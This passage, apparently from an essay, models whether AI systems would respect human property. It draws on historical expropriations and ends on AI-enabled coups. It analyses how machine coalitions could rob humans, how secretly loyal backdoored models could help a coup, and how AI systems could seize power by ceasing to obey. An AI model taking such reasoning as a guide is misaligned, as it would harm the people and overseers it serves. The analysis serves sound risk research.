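So the argument is much stronger for small holdings than for large ones. If humans own 0.1% of all wealth, machines that seized it would be risking their own wealth for almost nothing. If humans own 90%, the machines gain by seizing it even if 80% of the world's wealth is then lost, because the remaining 20% is twice what they had before. Alaska is an easy case because the gain from seizing its wealth would also be small. If the other 340 million or so Americans shared $1 trillion equally, they would each get about $3,000, which is little compared with the harm of a constitutional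 crisis.

The argument is therefore weakest now, while humans still own nearly everything. Assadi expects their share to shrink anyway, because AI systems will earn more and invest what they earn, but that could take a long time. At the growth rates in the earlier example (2% a year for humans and 10% for machines), a human share that starts at 90% takes about 58 years to fall to 10% and about 120 to fall to 0.1%. While humans can still punish thieves, they don't need the machines to worry about precedent. The dangerous period is when humans can no longer punish thieves but still own a large part of the world, perhaps through shares in companies that no longer employ any of them.

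*Dos Capital* asks why anyone should expect private property to survive once people own galaxies. In this model, humans' safety depends on the share of property they own, not its absolute size. They are as safe owning one galaxy out of ten thousand as one garden out of ten thousand, but they are at risk if they own most of the galaxies.

How large could $L$ be? Suppose the grab means that each machine now has a chance $q$ of losing everything in any given year. As with the machine that might lose its position, this lowers its effective discount factor from $\delta$ to $\delta(1-q)$. The value of a steady income then falls by the fraction

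$$L = 1 - \frac{1-\delta}{1-\delta(1-q)}$$

With $q$ at 1%, $L$ is about 4% for a machine with a discount factor of 0.8, 16% at 0.95 and 50% at 0.99. Patient machines stand to lose much more from a bad precedent because a small yearly risk adds up over a long future. Even so, a machine with a discount factor of 0.99 would need to expect a yearly risk of more than 9% before it left humans with 90% of everything, and one at 0.95 would need to expect more than 47%.

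$L$ probably isn't fixed. Taking 90% of the world's wealth from its owners would frighten the remaining owners more than taking 0.1%, so $L$ may rise along with $H$. To protect humans at every stage, $L$ would have to stay above $H$ as $H$ grows.

The machines could also take only part of what humans have. Machines with 10% of all wealth would nearly double their share by taking a tenth of human property, and $L$ would have to exceed 47% for this to leave them worse off. Taking part might cause less alarm than taking everything. Filan asked Assadi about a war in which humans lost something like 10% of their property. Assadi thought this a lot more likely if AI systems had no property of their own, and imagined that humans might then get less than they were supposed to, but still something.

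### Which machines would fear being next

Machines won't all have the same $L$. In Filan's interview, Assadi imagines weak "A" AIs, middling "B" AIs and very capable "C" AIs, all stronger than humans. The C AIs have little reason to fear being robbed, but the A AIs have good reason to, because they would be the weakest group left once humans had nothing.

Filan wasn't sure that the A AIs would see it this way. The others have a reason to keep them as long as they do useful work, so the A AIs might decide that the grab only concerned owners who had stopped contributing. Assadi answers that the A AIs will also stop contributing when better models replace them, and they will still have their savings. A norm that lets others take everything from those who no longer contribute is therefore bad for any AI that expects to be replaced.

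This assumes that AI systems keep becoming obsolete. Filan pointed out that progress might eventually stop, and that designers could make AI systems easy to upgrade, so that old ones need not fall behind. Assadi replied that even with technology at its limit, tastes would keep changing, and the machines that were best at making one toy might be no good at making the next. He also suggested that if machines could be upgraded indefinitely, perhaps humans could be too. It seems unlikely that upgrading a brain would be as easy as upgrading software designed to be upgraded, but Assadi's argument only requires that it be possible at a reasonable cost.

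Weaker AI systems could help protect humans even if they couldn't win a fight. Suppose the strongest systems do 60% of the world's work and weaker ones do 40%. If the strong systems rob humans, the weaker ones might go on strike or demand higher wages to offset the risk of being robbed too. Filan objected that the strong systems could rob the weaker ones as well and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. People who conquered Alaska couldn't fill it with copies of themselves. Assadi thought the weaker systems might wreck their own computers first, leaving nothing to steal. He added that an economy would always want small, cheap models for repetitive jobs, so the strong systems would only have to build them again. But that demand for small models helps humans less than he suggests, because the replacements could start with no savings and so have little to fear from theft.

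The strong machines might instead pay the weaker ones to go along with the grab, which is easier when humans own more. Suppose the weaker machines hold 40% of machine wealth and would lose 40% of whatever they held after the grab. If humans own 10% of everything, the weaker machines hold 36% and would need 60% afterwards to be no worse off. That would leave the strong machines with 40%, down from 54%, so no division would satisfy both groups. If humans own 90%, the weaker machines hold only 4% and would settle for 7%, while the strong machines would go from 6% to 93%. The weaker machines would still have to trust the strong ones to pay, which might be difficult just after they had seized human property.

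### A rule that covers only AIs

The most serious objection is that robbing humans might not frighten other AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make it in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Two AI systems could agree not to touch each other's things without negotiating first, and they wouldn't need to agree that most of the Earth belongs to humans if humans couldn't put up much of a fight. An AI system that robbed humans wouldn't get a reputation as a thief among other AI systems, just as a man who takes eggs from a hen in his barn doesn't get one among his neighbours. In the model, $L$ is then zero, and humans lose even their 0.1%.

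Simon Lermen, in *On owning galaxies*, reaches the same conclusion from the claim that all property rests on power. Human property rights, he writes, are entries in government databases that people already routinely ignore. He grants that AI systems might recognise one another's property, as countries find it better to follow international law than to go to war, but "We wouldn't be parties to their agreements." The comparison with countries partly counts against him, since Luxembourg is a party to many agreements with states that could easily conquer it. But Luxembourg was already a state when it made those agreements, and humans might not be included when AI systems make theirs.

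*Might law save us from uncaring AI* had already identified this danger in an otherwise hopeful argument. A clear dividing line makes a robbery easier to organise, because everyone on the strong side can guess that the others will join in. It also makes the robbery less frightening as a precedent. If no other line is as clear, robbing humans looks like a special case, and nobody should assume that the next robbery would be as easy.

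A lot depends on what lesson the surviving owners would draw. They might conclude that AIs may rob humans, in which case none of them is in danger. Or they might conclude that the strong may rob whoever has stopped being useful, which would endanger every machine that expects to become obsolete. If they gave the second reading even a 10% chance, and would lose half their wealth if it were true, $L$ would be 5%, which is enough to protect a small human share but not a large one.

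Assadi discusses three focal points that could replace the current one: property rights only for a single superintelligence, only for agents with a superhuman ability to coordinate, or only for AIs as such. He accepts that a single dominant superintelligence would have no reason to respect anyone's property, because there would be no other powerful agent to draw a lesson from the robbery. He doesn't think the other two are very likely.

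The two sides disagree about how well machines will be able to trust each other. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI systems may be able to inspect each other's minds for honesty, or redesign themselves to make this possible. Two systems could also supervise the building of a new one that both trusted to represent them. Humans couldn't take part, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them. Machines that can verify each other's intentions don't need to infer them from how each has treated humans.

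Assadi replies that even perfectly rational agents have trouble making deals, because they have private information they can't reveal without losing an advantage and can't always commit to keeping their promises. Sharing source code may not solve this, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. A jointly built enforcer, or "treaty bot", might contain a back door that one party secretly installed. He expects AI systems to coordinate better than humans do, but as long as they still predict each other's actions partly from past behaviour, they have some reason to care about precedent.

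Assadi seems right that coordination problems won't disappear completely, but the AIs-only rule can work despite them as long as it is obvious and suits the agents who enforce it. Humans can't read each other's minds, yet they agree almost universally that a farmer may take a hen's eggs.

Yudkowsky and Soares also use a thought experiment to argue that human ownership wouldn't last. They describe a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require the human residents to obey the mice, who decide by running across a board marked with options. They argue that nobody could say when or how this would end, but that we can predict fairly confidently that the humans would end up with nearly all the power.

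The prediction is convincing partly because the mice govern as well as own property. Hanson's retirees don't need to run the country they retire to. Human courts protect the property of babies, who would be no better than mice at using the board, and adults manage that property for them. But babies have relatives who care about them, and they will grow up to be adults. If neither fact has a counterpart among machines, the city of mice may still be the better comparison.

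### Ants, pigs and ice cream sellers

People often express the same pessimism by saying that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023) argues that this has little to do with how weak ants are. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms a day, or around $3 worth of sugar. She guesses that a colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5 a day, whereas light cleaning by humans costs around $35 an hour. Ants could have an even greater advantage cleaning inside pipes. Humans don't hire ants because they can't tell the ants what they want done or offer to pay them. AI systems will be able to talk to humans, so this obstacle won't apply.

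Grace acknowledges that ants can do many things humans can't, while humans may eventually have nothing to offer that machines couldn't do better themselves. She thinks that even an unskilled creature can sometimes be worth paying, for example to get out of the way. That leaves open whether a machine that wants people's land would pay them to leave or simply remove them, since being able to communicate makes a purchase possible without making theft any less attractive.

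Pigs are a harder case for the precedent argument. Filan suggested that animals do, in some sense, understand not wanting to be killed, and humans kill pigs anyway. If people were worried about the example they set for stronger agents, they should spare pigs in the hope that AI systems would then spare humans. Assadi replied that animals don't themselves follow a rule against killing, so humans who kill them aren't breaking a shared norm. Assadi added that most people have never thought about stronger agents arriving later, whereas AI systems could hardly avoid thinking about it.

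Filan answered that people who work on AI risk have thought about it a great deal. His impression was that they are more often vegetarian than the general population, but that most still aren't. This evidence is informal, but it comes fairly close to a direct test, and it counts against the argument. The test is imperfect because one person's diet has almost no effect on what any future AI system will do, whereas a coalition that robbed all of humanity would set a far more visible example.

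Assadi prefers to compare humans to a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man couldn't understand Amazon's contracts or internal software even if he studied them for years, but Amazon leaves his stall alone. Assadi concludes that agents can share a system of property rights even when some of them understand only its simplest parts. But the ice cream seller is also protected by the police, who are stronger than Amazon. The example shows that an unsophisticated owner can be safe where there is an enforcer, but not whether fear of precedent would protect him without one. Assadi adds that a shared legal system matters a lot. He argues from colonial history that the worst expropriations happened when a very advanced society suddenly met a much weaker one outside its legal system.

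### How many strong agents, how fast, and where the line falls

The precedent argument depends on there being several strong agents. Yudkowsky and Soares count any number of copies as one AI if they all work toward the same end, so a million copies of three models might amount to only three agents. Three agents with most of the world's power would find it much easier to plan a robbery than millions would. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know whether a single AI system will dominate, and they add that several might choose to merge or build a joint successor.

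More agents make a conspiracy harder to organise, but they also make it more likely that one will break the rule alone. Filan worried about a case where each AI system has, say, a 0.5% chance of expropriating humans, and the first to do it makes it easier for others to follow. If these chances are independent, there is a 39% chance that at least one of 100 such systems will rob humans, and a 92% chance with 500. Assadi agreed that this was somewhat concerning, but thought the other AI systems might police the robber to stop it from undermining property in general. They would have a reason to do so only if they thought the robbery threatened them, which is again the question of how large $L$ is.

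The speed of AI progress matters because machines can fear for their property only if they have had time to acquire some. Assadi discusses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth of how quickly AI systems could improve their own software. Its key quantity, $r$, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Improvement accelerates into an explosion if $r$ is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below 1. Assadi thinks recent history gives about even odds that $r$ is above 1. But he expects returns to be lower during an explosion, because it would be too fast for anyone to build many new chips or collect new data from the world. In January 2026 he put the chance of such an explosion at 5–10%. This is his own judgment, not a result of the model, and he says the estimates of $r$ he relies on are extremely noisy.

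If there is no explosion, he expects AI systems to join the economy gradually, because they are far better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. For a while they would need human partners and institutions. By the time they no longer did, they would own assets and hold contracts under laws inherited from human society, and would lose something by abandoning those laws. The wealth figures above suggest that this gradual process would have to last decades before the human share was small enough for a modest $L$ to protect it, unless machine wealth grows much faster than 10% a year.

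Finally, the dispute depends on how easy it is to draw a line around AIs. Assadi asks why the world should divide into AIs and humans rather than into coalitions that each contain both. An AI system that runs a company with human shareholders and customers may have more in common with them than with a rival company's AI system. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* recommends encouraging a wide range of robots and human–machine hybrids, so that nobody can say exactly where the law should stop applying. It also warns against applying different laws to humans and AIs from the start.

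Present law already draws roughly the line that would make a robbery easiest to organise, because humans can own property and AI systems can't. Assadi wants to let AI systems own property partly for this reason. He thinks that if humans deny them rights, AI systems will have an obvious cause to unite around, much as slaves did in the revolts where they killed free people indiscriminately.

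## What happened to weaker owners in history

Assadi argues partly from history, pointing out that conquerors have rarely taken everything from the people they defeated. The cases below mostly support this. He also thinks the weaker side tended to lose more when the gap in sophistication was larger, but the record is less clear on that. How much the weaker side kept seems to have depended at least as much on whether the stronger side wanted the land without the people on it.

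### Purchase and conquest in North America

The United States bought much of its land from Indian tribes. In the 1790s it had good reason to buy rather than fight, because the new government had little money and a small army. In 1791 a confederacy of tribes killed more than 600 U.S. soldiers in a single battle. Thomas Jefferson wrote the next year that an Indian war fought for the sake of a few intruding settlers would cost other taxpayers a thousand times what the settlements were worth.

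Anderson and McChesney (1994) tried to explain in *Raid or Trade?* why Native Americans and white settlers mostly bargained over land at first and fought later. In their model, each side compares what it would lose by fighting with what it would lose by bargaining. Kades notes in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* that the price of land then depends on what each side expects to happen in a fight.

As an invented example, suppose that a tract of land is worth 100 to the settlers and 60 to the tribe, and that a war would cost each side 10. At even odds, the settlers expect to gain 40 from a war (half of 100, less 10), so they will pay up to 60 for the land. The tribe expects to gain 20 from a war and will sell for anything above that. If the settlers' chance of winning rises to 90%, they expect to gain 80 from a war and will pay at most 20. The tribe now expects to lose 4 by fighting, so it would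 do better to give the land away than to fight. The settlers still buy the land, but for much less.

War breaks out when no price suits both sides. If the tribe thinks it has a 30% chance of winning, it will want at least 8, which the settlers would still pay. But suppose taxpayers elsewhere bear the settlers' costs, and the officers who do the fighting get promotions worth 5. Settlers and officers together then expect 95 from a war, so they will pay at most 5, which is less than the tribe will accept.

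Anderson and McChesney thought a standing army had roughly this effect. Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, a polemical essay, quotes them on professional soldiers "whose personal welfare increases with warfare". The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* adds their point that bargaining for land was harder with the Plains tribes, because they followed the bison and found it harder to enforce their claims. Eastern tribes mostly farmed and had clear rights to land that other tribes respected.

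They tested the theory by counting treaties and battles. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. After the army grew during the Civil War, battles rose sharply and treaties ceased. *Raid or Trade?*, the International Center for Law & Economics' summary of the paper, puts the turning point at about 1830.

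The counts fit the theory, but they don't show that the army was the cause. Treaties ceased partly because Congress voted in 1871 to stop making them, after the House of Representatives objected to its lack of say over them. The government kept acquiring land by statute and executive order. Massacres also didn't require professional soldiers. In 1864, troops killed peaceful Cheyennes at Sand Creek, and History News Network's *False Premises in a False Narrative Built on False Evidence* points out that the commander's regiment consisted of volunteers who had signed up for 100 days. An army court of inquiry condemned the killings.

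A treaty is also poor evidence that a tribe sold its land freely. Kades argues that the United States mixed force and purchase in whatever way made land cheapest. Battles were rare because it cost less to let settlers spread disease and thin out the game, and then bargain with a weakened tribe. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court confirmed that only the federal government could acquire land from Indians, which held prices down by keeping buyers from bidding against each other.

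In *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020) model how settlers coerce a tribe before buying its land. The settlers first choose how much violence to use, and the tribe chooses how much to resist. The settlers then make an offer for the land, and war follows only if the tribe rejects it. In the model, settlers use violence to lower the price even when both sides sign an agreement, and they use more when resistance is harder for the tribe. Outside activists who make resistance easier reduce the violence and raise the price.

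There is some evidence that force lowered prices. Wood (1992) tested the idea on treaties in *The elasticity of force*, a master's thesis that Anderson supervised, and concluded that the government used its military strength to pay less. In a sale that the Independent Institute essay describes as typical, the Santee Sioux of Minnesota sold 24 million acres in 1851 for $1,410,000, or about 6 cents an acre, when the government's minimum price for public land was $1.25 an acre. The government then failed to pay what it owed, and a short war followed in 1862.

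The legal historian Stuart Banner, in *How the Indians Lost Their Land* (2005), describes the transfers of Indian land as a spectrum from free exchange to outright theft. He also shows that American lawyers generally regarded tribes as owners of their land in 1790, but by the 1830s recognised only a right to occupy it, which the government could end. Commonplace, an online history journal, describes war, diplomacy and land purchase as parts of a single policy of ethnic cleansing.

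If machines became much stronger than humans, the same thing could happen without obvious robbery. Humans might still sign contracts and receive payment while the price of their land fell towards zero, because both sides knew what would happen if the humans refused to sell.

### The Cherokees

The Cherokees are a hard case for Assadi's view that a shared legal system protects weak owners. By the late 1820s they had a written constitution, courts, a newspaper and many productive farms, and treaties with the United States guaranteed their land. About 16,000 of them lived in the East, in a country of 13 million.

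After prospectors found gold on Cherokee land, Georgia extended its own laws over the territory and gave the land to white citizens by lottery. The Cherokees sued in the Supreme Court, which declined to hear their case in 1831 because it did not consider them a foreign nation. A year later, in *Worcester v. Georgia*, the Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia ignored the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it. Mike Hall also had to wait for someone to enforce the judgment in his favour over his house in Luton, but nobody ever enforced the Cherokees' judgment.

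In 1835 federal negotiators persuaded a small group of Cherokees to sign a treaty that gave up all the Cherokee Nation's eastern land for $5 million and territory in what is now Oklahoma. The Cherokee government protested that the group had no authority to sign. The Senate ratified the treaty anyway, by one vote more than it needed, and in 1838 the army began forcing Cherokees west. A common estimate is that 4,000 died. Counting treaties and battles can miss this kind of coercion, because the whole episode would be recorded as one treaty and no battles.

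Assadi regards removal as a mistake. He blames it on racist ideology and a shortage of police to keep white intruders out, and says it made other tribes less willing to trust American offers and worsened the later wars. If he is right, the United States was harmed by the bad precedent it set, but the prospect of that harm did not prevent removal. The Georgians who won land in the lottery were not the people who would fight on the Plains decades later. A coalition of machines would have the same problem if the members that gained most from a robbery suffered little of the resulting harm to the coalition.

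He contrasts Jackson with Jefferson, who wanted Indians to take up more efficient farming so that they would need less land and could give up most of it without harm. The contrast makes Jefferson's policy sound gentler than it was. In an 1803 letter to William Henry Harrison, governor of Indiana Territory, Jefferson wrote that he would be glad to see influential Indians run into debt at government trading posts, because they would then be willing to sell land to pay their debts.

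### Individual title under the Dawes Act

The 1890 census counted about 250,000 Indians and 63 million Americans in all. The army no longer had much reason to fear the tribes, and Congress turned to property law. The Dawes Act of 1887 let the president divide reservations into individual plots, usually 160 acres for the head of a family. The government was to hold each plot in trust for 25 years and then give the owner full title. It could buy any leftover land and open it to settlers.

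Many supporters of the Dawes Act of 1887 believed that private ownership would protect Indians from further losses. In 1934 John Collier, the Commissioner of Indian Affairs, told Congress that Indian landholdings had fallen from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million. That is a loss of about 2.2% a year for 47 years, with no war for most of that time. The government had acquired roughly two-thirds of the lost land as "surplus". Owners lost most of the rest after they received full title, through sales, unpaid taxes, debts and fraud.

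The courts offered little protection. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court held that Congress could break a treaty with a tribe and that judges would not question its motives. Allotment ended in 1934 when Congress changed its policy, partly because of pressure from reformers like Collier.

These owners had individual deeds under the same law as their neighbours, which is close to the position Assadi hopes humans will be in. But Congress had written a special law for them, and most had no vote until 1924. Their case is therefore weaker evidence against a legal system in which the weaker owners have equal rights and a real say in changing the rules, though it leaves open whether humans would keep that say.

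### The East India Company

The East India Company was a corporation that gained control of one state while depending on another. Queen Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 with a monopoly on English trade with Asia, and its directors worked to stay on good terms with those who protected its monopoly. James Mill, in his *History of British India* (1817), reported that its gifts to men in power rose from about £1,200 a year before 1688 to nearly £90,000 in 1693. By 1708 the Company and a rival it was merging with had lent the government £3.2 million.

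The East India Company's conquest of Bengal began with a battle at Plassey in 1757. Robert Clive had about 3,000 troops, most of them Indian, and the ruler of Bengal had perhaps 50,000. Clive won because he had made a deal with one of the ruler's generals, Mir Jafar, and with Bengal's leading bankers. The Company made Mir Jafar the new ruler, and he paid heavily in return. A committee of the House of Commons later counted about £2.2 million in presents to the Company's employees between 1757 and 1765.

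In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the East India Company the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The Company had recently helped defeat his army, and it promised him 2.6 million rupees a year in return. Robert Clive expected a surplus of about £1.65 million a year. The Company stopped paying the emperor within a decade but kept the revenues.

The Company now had the kind of stake in future taxes that Mancur Olson thought would moderate a ruler, but at first it showed little restraint. A famine struck Bengal in 1769 and 1770. Warren Hastings, its governor, later estimated that at least a third of the inhabitants had died, though some historians think this too high, and reported that the Company collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768. Its officials mostly hoped to get rich and go home within a few years, and its shareholders wanted dividends. A corporation has no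 natural lifespan, but this one acted impatiently because the people running it did. An AI system that had to satisfy impatient investors could also act impatiently.

Parliament brought the East India Company under control slowly. In 1767 the government demanded £400,000 a year from it. The Company ran out of cash in 1772 and needed a £1.4 million loan, to which Parliament attached conditions in the Regulating Act of 1773. In 1784 an act set up a government board to supervise the Company's rule in India. Parliament ended most of the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and ended its commercial business in 1833. The Crown took over its territories in 1858, after a large rebellion.

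Parliament was strong enough to take an empire away from the East India Company, but it compensated the shareholders well, and they had friends and votes in London. The act of 1833 guaranteed them a dividend of 10.5% on £6 million of stock, or £630,000 a year, and let the government buy them out for £12 million after 40 years. The money came from taxes on people in India, who had no friends or votes in London.

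Parliament could regulate the East India Company because the directors lived in London and the Company relied on the state for its charter, loans and naval protection. Even so, 27 years passed between the Battle of Plassey and the India Act of 1784, which put the Company under government supervision. Humans would be in a worse position against an AI system that didn't need a charter from them and grew faster than Parliament could legislate.

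### Indian princes and their guarantees

Many Indian rulers fared much better than the emperor. Assadi notes that some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. In 1947, more than 500 princely states still covered about two-fifths of the subcontinent.

The British had superior armies but few people in India, and it was cheap to rule through princes who collected taxes and kept order. But between 1848 and 1856 the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, annexed several states whose rulers had died without a natural heir, and he took the rich state of Awadh, citing misgovernment. Resentment over these annexations contributed to the rebellion of 1857. Most princes stayed loyal or neutral, and in 1858 Queen Victoria promised to respect their rights and seek no more territory.

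The British stopped taking the princes' property after seeing that taking one ruler's property alarmed others. This is probably the best historical evidence for the idea that a strong agent will spare weak owners for fear of setting a precedent. But the British also wanted the help of the princes' soldiers and administrators. The princes gave up control of foreign policy in return for their security, and the British sometimes deposed those who displeased them.

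Independent India eventually dispossessed the princes. Most signed their states over between 1947 and 1949, and Hyderabad did so only after the Indian army invaded. In exchange, the constitution guaranteed them tax-free payments known as privy purses. In 1971 Parliament amended the constitution to stop the payments. This was a milder version of the amendment against Alaskans that Assadi imagined. It targeted a small, rich group that no longer had a function, and India's economy did not collapse, perhaps because few other owners thought they were in the princes' position.

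### Tasmania

Assadi considers Tasmania the clearest case in which total expropriation was rational for the taker. Most estimates put its Aboriginal population at a few thousand when the British arrived in 1803. By 1830 there were about 24,000 colonists, who had guns and wanted the grasslands for sheep. They took the land without buying it. In the war that followed, which was worst between the mid-1820s and 1832, Aboriginal fighters killed more than 200 colonists and lost far more of their own. The government sent around 200 survivors to Flinders Island, off the north-east coast, where most of them died. The remaining 47 moved back to the main island in 1847.

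The Tasmanians were modern humans, and negotiation with them was possible. Assadi is wrong to liken them to humans of half a million years ago and to write that they had no authorities to negotiate with. They fought well enough that in 1830 the governor sent more than 2,000 men in a long line across the settled districts to drive them out, but the line captured only two people. The government had more success with George Augustus Robinson, a builder and lay preacher who travelled with Aboriginal guides and persuaded most of the remaining groups to lay down their arms.

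The historian Henry Reynolds, in *Fate of a Free People* (1995), argues that Aboriginal Tasmanians gave up their country as part of a negotiated peace. In 1846 some of the survivors petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had not been prisoners but had given up their country under an agreement that the government had failed to keep. Thousands of people in Tasmania today are descended from the Aboriginal Tasmanians, many through women who lived with sealers on the islands of Bass Strait, so Assadi is wrong to say that they died out.

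These corrections weaken the hope that humans would fare better than the Tasmanians because machines can speak human languages. The Tasmanians and the colonists did talk, and they apparently reached an agreement. But the Tasmanians had no means of holding the colonists to it, and the colonists wanted pasture more than they wanted Tasmanian labour.

### A useful group with no defences

Jewish moneylenders in medieval England were valuable to the ruler and almost entirely at his mercy. Barzel's 1992 study of such cases examined how medieval rulers' confiscations shaped the rise and fall of Jewish lending. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* cites the study to support the claim that strong agents treat weak ones better when they have a stable and encompassing interest in them.

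The history of Jews in England supports this only for a time. Jews had settled there after 1066 under royal protection. The king's officials kept records of their loans and helped them collect. The king could tax them without anyone's consent, so he gained when they prospered. But when Aaron of Lincoln, the richest lender in the country, died in 1186, Henry II took his whole estate, including about £15,000 in unpaid loans. In 1210, King John demanded a sum from the Jews that chroniclers put at 66,000 marks (£44,000).

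Henry III's taxes in the 1240s and 1250s did the most lasting damage to England's Jews, according to the historian Robert Stacey, and left them with much less to tax. Edward I banned Jews from lending at interest in 1275, and in 1290 he expelled the whole community of perhaps 2,000 or 3,000 people. Stacey argues that the expulsion was part of what Parliament asked for in return for agreeing to a general tax, which raised about £116,000.

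Earlier kings had taken so much from their Jewish subjects that Edward's yearly income from them was worth less than a single payment for expelling them. Their usefulness as lenders protected them only while it lasted and while the king was not desperate for money. They were also unpopular with borrowers, so a king could please other subjects by robbing them, and Christian landowners had little reason to think he would rob them next.

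### Where the comparison with machines breaks down

In several of these cases, the stronger side needed the weaker side's work. The Company needed Bengal's peasants to grow crops, the British needed the princes to govern, and English kings needed lenders while they could still tax them. American settlers and Tasmanian graziers had much less use for the people whose land they wanted, and those people lost the most. If human labour becomes nearly worthless to machines, the American and Tasmanian cases are better guides, even though Bengal is a better example of rule by a corporation.

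The stronger side also suffered losses when it fought. Wooster's *Military-Indian Conflict* reports that by 1900 the US Army had fought Indians in more than 1,500 battles and skirmishes and acknowledged more than 4,000 regular soldiers killed, wounded or missing. That is fewer than three per engagement, but it was enough to make buying land attractive for decades. A machine that could win without risking anything it valued would have less reason to pay.

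Both sides in these conflicts were human, which produced some sympathy even across large differences in power. Missionaries campaigned against Cherokee removal, and two of them went to prison in Georgia over it. Machines may or may not feel anything comparable. But humans design and train AI systems, which gives them a chance to build in restraint that no colonised people had with its colonisers. Humans also start out owning nearly everything the machines possess, which was never true of a colonised people and its conquerors, so machines have more to gain by seizing human property.

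The surviving evidence is also uneven. Treaties, lawsuits and petitions come from people who survived long enough to sign or write them, and many small killings on the American and Tasmanian frontiers went unrecorded. The record therefore probably understates the worst losses. It may also understate how often strong groups left weak ones alone, since those cases give historians less to write about.

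## Seizing the state that enforces property

The Cherokees and the Indian princes lost their property while most other owners around them kept theirs. A successful coup puts everyone's property at risk at once, because the new ruler controls the state that enforces property rights and can cancel or ignore any title. The ruler doesn't have to find each victim, as a thief does, or win each vote, as a lobbyist does. A coup is therefore the largest single threat to property, though not necessarily the most likely one.

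### What new rulers do with property

Rulers who took power in coups have usually seized property from particular owners, depending on who helped them to power, and few have abolished private property in general. The officers who overthrew Egypt's king in July 1952 capped individual landholdings at about 208 acres that September, and later confiscated the royal family's estates. Peru's generals seized an American-owned oil company six days after their coup in 1968. Idi Amin took power in Uganda in 1971, and the next year he gave most of the country's Asian residents 90 days to leave and handed their shops and factories to his supporters. In Chile, by contrast, Augusto Pinochet's government returned many companies that its elected predecessor had taken, although it kept the largest copper mines.

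Revolutions have tended to go further. By the end of 1960 Fidel Castro's government had taken nearly all American-owned property in Cuba, and a US commission later certified 5,913 claims for the losses, worth about $1.9 billion.

In *If You're Against Them You're With Us*, Albertus and Menaldo (2012) studied Latin American dictators from 1950 to 2002 and found that those who expropriated landowners, banks or resource companies lasted longer in power. They suggest that a new dictator robs the old elite partly to convince his own supporters that he won't switch sides. A ruler backed by machines would have fewer human supporters to convince, so he might have less reason to rob the old elite. He would also have less reason to share what he took.

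Some owners have recovered their property after the ruler who took it lost power. Uganda, for example, began returning Asian-owned property in earnest in the 1990s. Military governments also tend to be fragile, even though they control the weapons. Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2010), in *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, assume instead that military rule is permanent once it starts. In their model, the soldiers tax everyone at the rate that raises the most revenue and keep all of it. Permanent rule is unlike most human juntas, but it might fit a regime whose soldiers were copies of one obedient machine and never quarrelled.

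### Why coups have needed so many people

AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview with a researcher at the Forethought Institute for AI Strategy, starts with how people stage coups without AI. Plotters have always needed help from large numbers of soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse. The main worry is that AI would remove this obstacle.

On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within three hours, lawmakers had got inside and voted 190 to 0 to end it. One commander later testified that Yoon had told him to have the lawmakers dragged out, which Yoon denied. The soldiers didn't do it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it partly credited the soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

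Some people refuse a coup plotter's orders because they think the orders are wrong, and others because they expect to go to prison if the coup fails. Many refuse only because they are unsure whether anyone else will join in, so the plotter has to persuade each of them that the rest are already on his side.

A machine that obeys whoever holds its controls has none of these reasons to refuse. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for a government's AI agents that are not law-following, and argues that a government staffed largely by them would be much more prone to tyranny. A plotter needs people to freeze bank accounts, monitor opponents and change official records, as well as people to carry guns. Software could probably do the office jobs before robots could patrol a capital city.

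Armies still depend heavily on human soldiers, so a plotter today would have to recruit some. But governments are buying AI systems from private developers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

### How a small group could use AI to seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three risk factors. The first is open loyalty to a leader. A head of state could replace officers and civil servants with AI systems designed to put his orders above the law. This could happen publicly and gradually, with each replacement defended as a way to save money.

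Secret loyalty is harder to notice. Someone at an AI company could train a model to behave normally until it had a chance to help a particular person take power. If several branches of government then bought the model, that person would have agents in all of them. AI systems that help design their successors could pass the loyalty on.

The remaining factor is exclusive access to advanced AI. If AI speeds up AI research, the leaders of one project could for a while have AI that is much better at strategy, hacking and weapons design than anything available to others, including their own government. They might then be able to seize power without help from anyone inside the army.

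Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers:

- train their systems to refuse to help with coups, and have several independent groups test whether they do refuse;
- audit models for secret loyalties and protect them from tampering;
- tell outsiders what their systems can do, and share the strongest capabilities with several independent parties.

They want governments to require these measures and supervise the leading projects. They also want armies to buy AI systems from more than one supplier, so that no single person directs enough of the systems to stage a coup.

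The head of a government may be the one plotting the coup, and can't be relied on to enforce rules against himself. The rules therefore have to be in place, with courts and legislators able to check that they are followed, before he has much to gain by breaking them. Sharing capabilities is also risky, because each additional group with a dangerous capability could misuse it. Sharing the ability to detect and stop a coup would be better than sharing the ability to carry one out, but a system that is good at finding weaknesses in military software will usually be useful for both.

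### When AI systems seize power for themselves

AI systems might also seize power without a human plotter. If they already served as police and soldiers, they would only have to stop obeying. Otherwise they would have to break into the systems that control weapons, or persuade or pay people to act for them.

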